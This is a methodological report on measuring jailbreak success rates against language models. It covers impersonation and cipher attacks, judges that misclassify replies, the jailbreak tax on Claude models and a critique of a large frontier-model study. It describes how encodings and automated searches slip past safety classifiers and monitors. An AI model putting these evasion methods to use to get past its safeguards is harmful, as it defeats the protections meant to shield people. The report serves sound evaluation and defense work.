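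The correct interpretation of the results depends on the publisher's rule, which the tester should write down beforehand. If nobody may learn the murderer's name from the chatbot, all four rates should be close to zero. If staff may, the confirmed version should nearly always get an answer, and the other three should not. A high rate for the unconfirmed copy-editor would be a failure under either rule. But if the publisher had decided to trust users who say they are staff, the same rate would be intended and should not count toward the ASR.

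As with roleplay, the tester should also try the same versions with harmless questions. A chatbot that won't give the copy-editor the book's publication date is refusing people because they mentioned their jobs rather than resisting impersonation.

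## Encoded payloads

A false credential leaves the harmful request in plain words. An encoding hides the request, so a model may fail to answer simply because it can't read the question. An encoded request has to pass three steps before it is any use to an attacker:

1. **Decoding:** the model works out what the request says.
2. **Refusal:** the model doesn't refuse the request it has decoded.
3. **Competence:** the model gives a useful answer, even though it also has to handle the encoding.

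Suppose a reader sends a question in cipher to the chatbot that must not name the murderer. The chatbot might misread it as a question about the murder weapon. It might decode the question and refuse. Or it might decode the question, agree to help and name the wrong character.

If a success means a useful answer, the ASR is the product of three shares:

ASR = *d* × *a* × *q*

Here *d* is the share of requests that the model decodes, *a* is the share of decoded requests that it doesn't refuse, and *q* is the share of its answers that are useful. In an invented example, a model decodes 60% of the requests, answers 10% of those, and gives useful help in 50% of its answers. The ASR is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 3%. A judge that accepted any attempt at an answer would report 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%.

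The model's overall refusal rate is even harder to interpret. It refuses 54 of the requests it can decode, but its replies to the 40 it can't decode might be guesses, repetitions of the code or further refusals. The refusal rate could therefore be anywhere from 54% to 94% without any change in how the model responds to requests it can decode.

### How the same low rate can arise twice

A more capable model usually decodes more, which raises the ASR unless safety training also improves. Here are three invented models:

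| | Decoded | Not refused once decoded | Useful once answered | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model F, which can rarely read the encoding | 10% | 60% | 50% | 3% |
| Model G, its more capable successor | 90% | 60% | 80% | 43% |
| Model H, the successor after better safety training | 90% | 4% | 80% | 3% |

Models F and H have the same ASR, but F answers most of the harmful requests it can decode. An attacker would do much better by finding an encoding that F decodes more easily or by waiting for Model G. Model H decodes nearly all the requests and refuses nearly all of them, so its developer has largely fixed the mismatched generalization for this encoding.

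In tests published in August 2026, encrypted instructions extracted private data from the chatbot Grok in about 40% of 20 attempts. Xakep's *Исследователи обошли защиту Grok и Gemini, отправляя ИИ зашифрованные промпты* (2026) attributes most of the failed attempts to decoding errors rather than detection.

### Obfuscation works better on capable models

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, found that most obfuscation attacks depend heavily on the target. This is the comparison of 17 jailbreaks whose 160 requests Chouldechova and colleagues criticized, and the published version covers nine models. The table gives ASRs for three of its four obfuscation attacks on five of those models:

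| Model | Direct request | Base64 | Base64 with instructions about the reply | Translation into Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 1% | 21% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 | 47% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44% | 14% | 31% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 49% | 74% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 49% | 78% | 49% |

Base64 did at least as well as the direct request on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, but far worse on the other seven models. It succeeded 16% of the time on average across all nine, compared with 42% for direct requests. A tester who saw only these averages would conclude that Base64 makes models safer. The fourth attack, which replaces suspicious wording with harmless-looking synonyms instead of encoding it, succeeded at least 32% of the time on every model.

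Chu and colleagues suggest that only the more capable models could process encoded text and rare languages, but they didn't measure decoding. The result for Llama 3.1 is hard to explain by caution alone, because the model answered 39% of the same requests when they were in plain words. Zhang, Xu and colleagues later tested the same model and found that it couldn't decode Base64 (*Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, 2026).

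The nine models date from 2023 and 2024, and many of the requests were mild, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. The more important finding is that an encoding's success rate depends on the target model, so a tester can't use the rate on one model to estimate the rate on another, even roughly.

### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

Decoding a request also takes effort that the model could otherwise spend on the answer. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance the jailbreak tax. Zhu, Wang and two colleagues (2026) measured it in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, testing five Claude models with 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers. All four work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

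They used harmless multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks that test knowledge of biology and scientific reasoning. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, because a real attacker would also tune her prompts. They did the same without a jailbreak to get the baseline. The loss on each benchmark is

1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it)

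The averages below come from the published accuracies for each benchmark. The last column is the mean of five losses, so it doesn't exactly match the ratio of the other two columns.

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Accuracy with a jailbreak | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61% | 41% | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 52% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 57% | 18.6% |
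| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 68% | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 69% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 84% | 76% | 7.7% |

Under a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking was nearly as accurate as Opus 4.5 without one. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model's help much worse.

The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the type of attack. Jailbreaks based on roleplay or injected instructions lowered Haiku 4.5's accuracy considerably, but the losses were mostly below 10% from Sonnet 4 onwards. Complex ciphers caused large losses in the weaker models, and these losses shrank more gradually as the models improved. The most capable models handled simple codes such as Base64 and Morse code with almost no loss, but a few ciphers remained difficult for every model.

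Much of the improvement came from better decoding. The researchers reviewed transcripts from three of the models on one benchmark and found a correlation of 0.793 between decoding success and accuracy. Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

A model that decodes a question correctly can still answer it badly. Scores fell by an average of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require a lot of reasoning, and by 12.0% on a benchmark that mostly tests recall. Even Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking fell from 97% to 73% on questions about cloning procedures. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work by Guo and colleagues, who found that models reason poorly in a cipher even when they can translate it accurately. Five benchmarks are too few to establish that reasoning explains the difference in losses, since the benchmarks also differ in subject and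 length.

The losses may be larger when a model works as an agent on a long task with tools. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without refusing lost an average of 40% under nine jailbreaks. When the researchers told it to keep working in cipher, it repeatedly slipped back into plain text, where a monitoring system could have caught it.

The benchmark questions were harmless, so the study measures decoding and competence but not how often Claude would refuse or help with a harmful request in cipher. It may also understate the losses from difficult ciphers, because in the two-turn versions the model received the answer options in plain text and could sometimes choose correctly without decoding the question.

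### Why red-teamers still use ciphers

The 19 cipher attacks seem to conflict with the view that encodings have stopped working against well-defended models. Outsiders submitted eleven of them to Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays for reports of weaknesses. Three came from expert red-teaming organizations and only five from the academic literature. People who attack deployed systems evidently think ciphers are worth trying.

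However, most of these attacks no longer get past the safeguards. Zhu and colleagues applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology prompts on the three models that Anthropic protects with classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the conversation. Most jailbreaks almost never got past the current classifier. Some complex ciphers evaded it for 52 to 92% of the prompts, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

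The most effective attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, searches automatically for text that misleads the classifier instead of using a cipher. It evaded the classifier for 92 to 100% of the prompts and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. These evasion rates are not ASRs, because the classifier may also let through a refusal or a garbled reply.

Attackers have reason to try ciphers even if most of them fail, because a cipher can hide a request from a classifier that decodes less well than the model it protects. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) tested two open screening models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful prompts in Base64. Neither model blocked any of them (95% interval for each block rate, 0 to 4%). A developer can fix this for a familiar encoding, for example by decoding the text before screening it, but an attacker can then invent another encoding and explain it to the model.

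The age of the encoding therefore explains much of the apparent conflict. Base64 is public and fixed, so developers have had years to train and screen against it. They can't do the same for a new cipher, and more capable models are more likely to follow one. Old encodings can also still work against weaker defenses, as the 75% success rate of adaptive Base64 attacks on Llama Scout suggests.

If a tester gets no successes with Base64 on a well-defended model, the developer probably covered Base64. To find out whether the protection extends to other encodings, the tester should also try one that is unlikely to appear in the safety data, after checking that the model can read it.

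She should also check whether her prompt combines the cipher with other techniques. Thirteen of the 19 cipher attacks count as combinations because they use at least one other technique, such as a persona or a disguised reply.

### Refusing the encoding instead of the harm

A model that can read the encoding may still refuse for the wrong reason. Zhang and colleagues tested this on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes. They first sent each request in plain words. They then replaced some letters with lookalikes and wrapped the result in a template that announced the encoding. As a control, they also sent the plain request inside the same template.

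The table gives the share of requests that each model refused, with harmful requests first and harmless ones second:

| Model | Plain request | Plain request in the template | Encoded request in the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% / 10% | 99% / 83% | 98% / 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% / 11% | 92% / 12% | 88% / 33% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 96% / 16% | 98% / 46% | 93% / 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% / 1% | 60% / 12% | 91% / 64% |

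Llama refused 98% of the harmful encoded requests and 99% of the harmless ones. If the researchers had sent only harmful requests, it would have looked like the safest model. The template caused most of the refusals of harmless requests, since Llama refused 83% of them inside it even without encoding. For Qwen, the template made almost no difference, and the changed letters caused the extra refusals.

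Llama refused these requests even though it could read them. In a separate test, all four models decoded between 88% and 98% of the text in this encoding. Mistral couldn't decode any of the text in another encoding, and it refused every request, harmful or harmless. Both models would get an excellent score on a test that used only harmful requests, although Llama was reacting to the format and Mistral couldn't read the text.

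The same problem can hide an improvement. Between the first and last of the three training stages at which Tülu 3 was released, refusals of harmful encoded requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change small enough to be chance. Refusals of harmless encoded requests fell from 79% to 48%, so the model had become much better at telling the two apart.

Zhang and colleagues tested small models and make no claim about frontier systems. The results also differ between encodings. Llama could read a second encoding perfectly, and it refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones written in that encoding.

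### What to record

For each encoding, a tester should record decoding accuracy on harmless text, refusal after decoding and the quality of the answers.

To measure decoding accuracy, she can ask the model to write out only the decoded text. The text should be harmless, because a model that refuses to decode a harmful request would appear unable to read it. It should also resemble the base requests in length and vocabulary. Harmless text seems to be a good substitute, because Zhang and colleagues found that decoding rates for harmless and harmful text were within 2 percentage points of each other in 15 of 16 cases.

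When scoring decoded text, *Unread or Unenforced?* accepts near matches but also checks that the important words are present. If every test sentence starts with the same phrase, a reply can be 90% similar to the original text and still lack the actual request. The model should have the same tools and reasoning settings in the decoding test as in the attack, since a model that can run code may decode much more than one that can't. A tester who hasn't measured decoding for an encoding should mark it as unknown, not zero.

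To measure refusal after decoding, an evaluator should count refusals only among harmful requests that the model can decode. She should report this rate alongside the refusal rates for harmless requests in the same encoding, and for both harmful and harmless requests in plain text inside the same template.

Replies that only repeat the encoded text need a separate category. Zhang and colleagues gave their judge 1,500 replies containing only encoded text, and it labeled every one a refusal, as its instructions required. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) warns of the opposite error, where a judge mistakes a repeated harmful request for harmful content and a repeated harmless question for an answer. The same reply can lower or raise the ASR, depending on the judge.

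Answer quality is the hardest to measure because few harmful requests get an answer. In the example at the start of this section, the 50% figure is based on six answers, so its 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 81%. A tester can estimate more precisely how much the encoding reduces the model's ability by asking a few hundred harmless questions with known answers, both in plain text and encoded. This assumes, as Zhu and colleagues did, that the loss is similar for harmful requests. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20% under a cipher, many of the harmful answers given under that cipher are probably wrong too, and the tester should check them before counting them as successes.

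## Judging the answers and reading a full breakdown

A wrong answer under a cipher is only one kind of reply that a judge can misclassify. The chatbot that must not name the murderer could give a reader any of these:

| Kind of reply | What the chatbot writes | What the reader learns | Verdict of a search for refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then an answer | It can't reveal the ending, but the gardener's confession is very moving | The murderer | Refusal |
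| Compliant opening, no substance | It would be delighted to help, and what a clever plot it is | Nothing | Success |
| Partial answer | The murderer is one of the two sisters | Something | Success |
| Empty answer | Nothing | Nothing | Success |
| Garbled decoding | A translation of the reader's question | Nothing | Success |

Keyword matching, the simplest kind of judge, searches the reply for stock refusal phrases and counts every reply without one as a success. It gets at least four of these five replies wrong. The rule-based judge in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also treats replies under 50 characters as refusals, which catches the empty ones. But a reply that gave only the murderer's name would also count as a refusal.

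Such errors affect some strategies far more than others. Nguyen and colleagues used three judges to score eight attacks on three small open models. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Keyword matching counted 144 of 150 cases as successes (96.0%), a trained classifier counted 94 (62.7%), and a model that scored usefulness counted four (2.7%). Translation ranked first of the eight attacks with the first two judges and last with the third. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

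The classifier wasn't always more lenient than the usefulness judge. It rated none of the attempts using nested science-fiction stories as successful, while the usefulness judge rated 37.3% as successful.

### StrongREJECT and its successors

The usefulness judge followed the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, developed it after trying to reproduce a published success rate of 43% for translating requests into Scots Gaelic. They found that GPT-4's replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their judge is a language model that decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

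(1 − *refused*) × (*specific* + *convincing*) / 2

where *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply rated 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 0.75) / 2, or about 0.63. An enthusiastic opening with nothing after it should score close to zero, like a refusal.

To test the StrongREJECT judge, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies to 17 jailbreaks, and used the median rating for each reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated the human ratings by an average of 0.48 and StrongREJECT by 0.01. Keyword matching's ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to reverse the human order. StrongREJECT's correlation was 0.85.

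A convincing answer can still be wrong, so several newer judges try to check its substance. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. For the detective novel, these might be who did it, why, and how the detective found out. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) includes a version of JADES that also checks claims against Wikipedia. The judge in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) compares the reply with a reference answer, and *GuidedBench* (2025) provides scoring guidelines for each question. Many jailbreaks with nearly perfect published success rates scored lower on GuidedBench because their answers left out key details.

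*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of replies that people had labeled. JADES agreed with the labels most often, on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT came second with 89.5% and 93.0%. The study is by a single independent researcher. The first set comes from the developers of JADES, but JADES also came first on the second set, which was built for a rival judge. StrongREJECT trailed JADES by only about 11 of 400 replies on the first set, so it remains a reasonable choice.

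Some judges deliberately measure willingness instead of usefulness. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) counts an attempt to comply as a success even if the answer is vague or incorrect. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts only real help towards the harmful goal, so it scores incoherent text as safe and ignores disclaimers. The first definition is better for a developer checking whether refusal training held, and the second is better for someone estimating what an attacker could obtain.

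Partial answers need their own label, as failed decodings do, because either definition can otherwise hide them. The main judge in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* sorts replies into harmful, partial, refused and confused, with "confused" meaning that the model failed to decode the request. The study counts partial answers as harmful, but the researchers chose this rule after seeing the judge's results. A tester should choose the rule before seeing any results, and publish the harmful and partial rates separately.

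### Why low success rates are the hardest to judge

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Recall is the share of harmful replies that it labels harmful, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it labels harmful. If the true ASR is *t*, the judge will report on average

*recall* × *t* + *false positive rate* × (1 − *t*)

Suppose a judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, which is about the rate Mu found for JADES:

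| True ASR | Reported ASR | Share of reported successes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |

The judge makes the weakest strategy look nearly six times as effective as it is and slightly understates the strongest. The second strategy is ten times as effective as the first but appears only 2.3 times as effective. So a judge can distort a breakdown even if it has the same error rates for every strategy.

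The last column of the table is the judge's precision. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, suggests multiplying the reported ASR by the precision to remove false successes. But this judge's precision varies from 15% to 95% across strategies, so a tester needs people to label a sample of replies for each one. The correction also doesn't account for harmful replies that the judge missed. Gao tested three small language models as judges, and they found between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies.

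### Refusals that hide an answer

Some judges miss harmful replies because of how they begin. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added sentences before or after 300 harmful replies without changing the replies themselves. When a token refusal came first, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", even though its general instructions warned about refusals followed by harmful detail. The figure fell to 1.7% with shorter, StrongREJECT-style instructions that told it to grade only the harmful content.

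The added sentences barely affected most of the eight judges, but the exceptions had different weaknesses. Llama Guard 4, a model built to screen conversations, changed 12.3% of its correct verdicts when a sentence presented the content as university course material. Another screening model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, never changed more than 1.2%, which is within its normal variation between repeated runs.

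These weaknesses matter when breaking down results by strategy because the strategy affects how a reply begins. A model that accepts a false teaching credential may well present its answer as course material. A tester whose judge has Llama Guard 4's weakness would then underestimate how well authority impersonation in particular works.

People make the same mistake. In two of the cases where Gao's annotators disagreed, a refusal at the start of the reply had misled one of them. Anyone checking a judge therefore has to read whole replies instead of previews.

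### When several judges agree

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on replies to five kinds of attack, including direct requests with repeated sampling. The judges did little better than chance, and on some requests they were nearly unanimous and wrong.

The chance-level result understates how well these judges perform in general. A version of StrongREJECT had already judged every reply in the test harmful, so the obvious refusals were missing. The result applies to the difficult cases that remain after a first judge has filtered the replies.

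Many false successes can build up in a large search. The dataset contains replies that the first judge had flagged. People rated 5,205 of them harmless and 1,437 harmful, so 78% were harmless. (The paper swaps the two percentages.) One of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and even a false positive rate of 0.1% would then produce about ten false successes.

The choice of judge can also reverse a comparison of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave one jailbreak a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

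### The AI4I study

A large breakdown of recent models appears in the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). The institute, known as AI4I, attacked Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 base requests in ten harm categories, and later added Fable 5.1. It used four families of attack:

- **Tree search:** an attacker model writes several versions of the request, a scorer rates the replies, and the attacker develops the most promising versions for up to three steps.
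- **Iterative rewriting:** the attacker rewrites a prompt after each refusal, for up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel runs.
- **One-shot persuasion:** the attacker rewrites the request once in a persuasive form, without seeing any reply.
- **Static templates:** a program puts the request through six fixed transformations.

The scorer flagged apparent successes during the attacks. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed the flagged replies, and AI4I counted a reply as a success if at least four judges rated it harmful.

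| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |
| Iterative rewriting | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
| Static templates | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | Not run |
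| Tree search and persuasion together | 902 of 15,652 (5.76%) | 426 of 15,652 (2.72%) | 1,282 of 15,652 (8.19%) |

All three models gave some harmful answers in every harm category, and the attacker needed no human help. That conclusion would hold even if the judges made a fair number of mistakes, but the comparisons between attacks and between models should be interpreted more cautiously.

The last row combines persuasion and tree search, the only two attack families that AI4I ran on all three models. It is an average over attempts, so it understates what someone with both attacks could obtain. For Fable 5.1, the share of base requests answered under at least one of the two attacks (the any-strategy rate) must be between 8.8% and 16.4%. It is 8.8% if persuasion succeeded only on requests where tree search also did, and 16.4% if the two never succeeded on the same request.

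Iterative rewriting covered only 38 of the 55 harm subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, so its row isn't comparable with the others. In the three harm categories that both attacks covered completely, rewriting had 156 successes and tree search had 117, even though rewriting is slightly behind tree search on Fable 5 in the table.

### What the attack families can't show

AI4I doesn't report how often the models answered direct requests. It claims that none of the harmful requests it prints succeeds when stated plainly, but it reports no test of this. The request set includes medical, legal and financial advice, and models may answer some of those questions without any attack. The success rates in the table therefore don't show how much the attacks improved on direct requests. Sending every request once in plain words would have taken 7,826 attempts per model, a sixth of the number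 AI4I used for static templates.

The families also don't match the strategies in this report. The persuasion family combines authority, roleplay and hypotheticals, so we can't tell from the 7.63% for Fable 5.1 whether the model complied because of false credentials or because of stories. The static family combines Base64 and ciphers with a "Do Anything Now" roleplay, requests split into pieces, example conversations and a prompt in the style of an encyclopedia article.

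AI4I gives no separate rates for the six templates, but its totals limit how high the rate for any one template could be. Even if all 80 successes on Opus 4.8 came from one template, its success rate would be 1.0% of the 7,826 requests. For Fable 5, the limit is 0.2%. These are also the highest possible rates for an attacker who tries all six templates on each request, so they are fairer to compare with tree search than the averages across templates, 0.17% and 0.04%.

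The finding that well-known static templates rarely work on these two models looks sound, provided the scorer detected most of the successes. AI4I also concludes that obfuscation alone is no longer a viable attack on frontier models. A test of six public templates on two models from one company can't establish that, and the study didn't check whether the models could decode the ciphers.

AI4I also concludes that adaptive attacks are far more effective than static ones. But roughly half of the successful tree searches against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 succeeded at the first step, when the attacker usually hasn't seen a reply to adapt to. One-shot persuasion, which never adapts, did nearly as well as tree search on Fable 5.1. Much of the advantage over static public templates may come from using a capable model to write a new prompt for each request.

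### Successes that the judges never saw

The five judges could reject false successes, but they couldn't find harmful replies that the scorer had missed. AI4I acknowledges that its rates are therefore lower bounds. Missed replies would distort the lowest rates most. The scorer flagged only about 61 of the 7,826 persuasion attempts on Fable 5. If 1% of the other attempts had produced harmful replies, they would add about 78 successes to the 33 that the judges confirmed, raising the ASR from 0.42% to 1.4%. On Fable 5.1, the same error would raise the rate only from 7.6% to 8.5%.

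If 1% of the unflagged replies to static templates on Opus 4.8 were harmful, the true rate would be about 1.2% instead of 0.17%. The scorer could easily miss such replies if the model answered in code. AI4I could estimate the error by giving the judges a random sample of unflagged replies from each family.

AI4I also changed the scorer during the study, using the attacker model for tree search on Fable 5.1 and a separate model for the other two targets. The judges confirmed 93.8% of the successes flagged for Fable 5.1, compared with 54.4% for Opus 4.8 and 59.9% for Fable 5. The new scorer may have flagged only the clearest successes, in which case tree search worked better on Fable 5.1 than the table shows. But the judges also confirmed more of the persuasion successes on Fable 5.1, where the scorer hadn't changed, so Fable 5.1's harmful answers may also have been clearer.

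### How the vote threshold changes the ranking

AI4I kept every judge's vote and published the combined rate for tree search and persuasion at each possible threshold:

| Votes needed | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
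| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate at every threshold. Opus 4.8 has the highest rate when one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 has the highest when three or more are required. Judging by the first row alone, Opus 4.8 looks slightly easier to attack than Fable 5.1, but in the last row Fable 5.1 looks three times as easy to attack as Opus 4.8.

Requiring all five votes instead of four cuts the rate by a factor of 4.2 for Opus 4.8, 3.3 for Fable 5 and 2.0 for Fable 5.1, although AI4I writes that the factor is similar for every model. Most of this drop depends on one judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which called only 20.0% of all the flagged replies harmful. The other four judges ranged from 58.3% to 66.5% and mostly agreed with one another. When a reply gets four votes, they usually come from these four judges, so requiring a fifth gives Gemini a veto.

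The top rows may understate Fable 5.1's rate. Lowering the threshold can only add replies that the scorer flagged, and the scorer used for Fable 5.1's tree searches may have flagged fewer borderline cases. With the original scorer, Fable 5.1 might have had the highest rate in every row. Opus 4.8's lead at one or two votes is too small to trust.

Nobody has checked the votes against a large human sample, but AI4I read some of Fable 5.1's replies to persuasion that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth of them opened with a refusal or an educational or defensive purpose, and most of these then gave the requested content. AI4I counts them as successes. The scoring rules in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* treat educational and defensive answers as safe, so a judge that followed those rules might score some of these replies as safe. The difference could matter most for psychological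 manipulation, where AI4I reports its highest rate for any subcategory (45.6% on Fable 5.1) and where a description of a manipulator's tactics can help a victim as well as an abuser.

### Empty answers and robustness

Fable 5 often returned no text. It gave a non-empty reply in 56.1% of the tree search and persuasion attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. AI4I therefore recalculated the rates using only the attempts that produced text. The shares of non-empty replies below are derived from the published rates.

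| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tree search:** non-empty replies | 84% | 52% | 73% |
| ASR, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| ASR, non-empty replies only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| **Persuasion:** non-empty replies | 98% | 61% | 80% |
| ASR, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| ASR, non-empty replies only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Under tree search, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are too close to tell apart after the recalculation. Fable 5.1 is still about two points worse, which is more than chance would explain if the attempts were independent. Under persuasion, the differences between the models remain large.

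AI4I concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes mostly from how often it declines to reply, and that its resistance to persuasion is real. The evidence supports the second conclusion well, at least in comparison with Opus 4.8, which AI4I tested with the same attacker and scorer. Persuasion succeeded about seven times as often on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5 before the recalculation, and more than four times as often after it.

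The first part doesn't follow, because leaving out empty replies can raise a success rate without making a model easier to attack. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 50 of 1,000 requests and refuses the other 950 in writing. Its ASR is 5%. The developer then adds a filter that returns an empty reply to 480 of the requests the model would have refused. An attacker still gets the same 50 answers, but the ASR among non-empty replies is now 50 out of 520, or 9.6%. Fable 5's figures would look like this if most of its empty replies had replaced written refusals.

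AI4I also describes the persuasion results as a comparison on prompts that all three models answered. But it dropped each model's empty replies only from that model's rate, so the rates cover different sets of requests. If Fable 5 tended to return nothing for the most dangerous requests, its remaining ones were milder than those of Opus 4.8. A fairer comparison would use only the requests for which both models returned text.

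The study doesn't establish why the replies were empty. A likely reason is that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have separate safety classifiers that can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the service then returns a normal response with a refusal code instead of an error message. Opus 4.8 isn't among the models listed there, although Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that could stop earlier Claude models too. A technical fault could also produce an empty reply, so a tester should record the code and keep classifier refusals, written refusals and faults separate.

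Whether an empty reply should count as robustness depends on what the tester is evaluating. If the tester is evaluating the whole service, a blocked request is a failed attack, so the rate over all attempts is the right one. To evaluate the model's own training, the tester would ideally test the model without the classifier.

Some services also retry a declined request on another model. The documentation for Inspect, evaluation software from UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), lists Opus 4.8 as the only permitted substitute for Fable 5. In tree searches on cybersecurity requests, 11.4% succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 0.6% on Fable 5. A service that retries declined requests on Opus 4.8 could therefore lose part of the protection of Fable 5's classifier.

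AI4I sent no harmless requests, so the study can't show whether Fable 5 blocked harmful requests accurately or blocked almost anything that sounded risky.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

In AI4I's most surprising result, persuasion succeeded 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on its predecessor, Fable 5. AI4I calls this a genuine regression, but it had also changed the attacker that wrote the prompts, from a version of Qwen3-32B for the first two models to a version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B for Fable 5.1. It gives three reasons to doubt that the new attacker explains the whole difference.

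The first assumption is that a better attacker should help every family of attack about equally. AI4I reports that the gap under tree search is "exactly zero" once empty replies are excluded, but its table gives 9.7% and 12.1%. The assumption is also doubtful because persuasion allows the attacker only one prompt, so the quality of the writing may matter more than in a search that allows retries.

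AI4I's second reason is that tree search successes on child-safety requests fell from 76 to 41, and a better attacker can't make a model safer. The model may well have improved there, but the scorer for tree search had also changed. AI4I also cites this drop as evidence that targeted repairs work, but persuasion successes in the same category rose from 1 to 34, so the total barely changed, from 77 to 75.

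AI4I points out that the two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family. But it switched because the first was no longer the strongest available, which suggests it expected the new one to do better.

The new attacker would have to be 18 times as successful as the old one against the same model to explain the whole difference. That seems unlikely for two models of similar size, so Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade, but we don't know by how much. AI4I defends only the direction of the change.

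AI4I could settle the question without writing new prompts, because one-shot persuasion doesn't depend on the target's replies and AI4I's software logs every attempt. Sending each model the prompts used on the other would take 15,652 requests. If Fable 5 also resisted the newer prompts, the change would be in the model. If it gave in to them about as often as Fable 5.1 did, the change would be in the attacker.

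## Narrow weakness or general failure

If AI4I confirmed that Fable 5.1 is easier to persuade than Fable 5, Anthropic would still need to know whether persuasive prompts exploit a single gap in training that otherwise works, or are one of many ways to get past a model whose refusals depend largely on how a request is worded.

The same question applies to the two invented models that both average 10%. Model A answers 38% of requests that include a claim of authority and at most 1% with any other strategy. Model B answers between 9% and 11% with every strategy.

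### Two explanations for an uneven breakdown

Model A may have a *local gap*, meaning that its training to recognize harmful requests works for direct requests, roleplay and ciphers but included too few examples of false credentials. The low rates for the other three strategies support this explanation. If it is right, training on false credentials should fix most of the problem.

The other explanation is *form-dependent refusal*, in which the model refuses prompts that resemble those in its safety training, and the harm itself has little influence. Direct requests, well-known roleplay prompts and common ciphers all appear in that training, so the model refuses them. It answers many requests that come with a false credential because the training didn't cover them, and it might do the same with any other strategy the training missed. The three low rates would then be the result of training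 against each strategy separately, and wouldn't reliably predict how the model would handle a new one.

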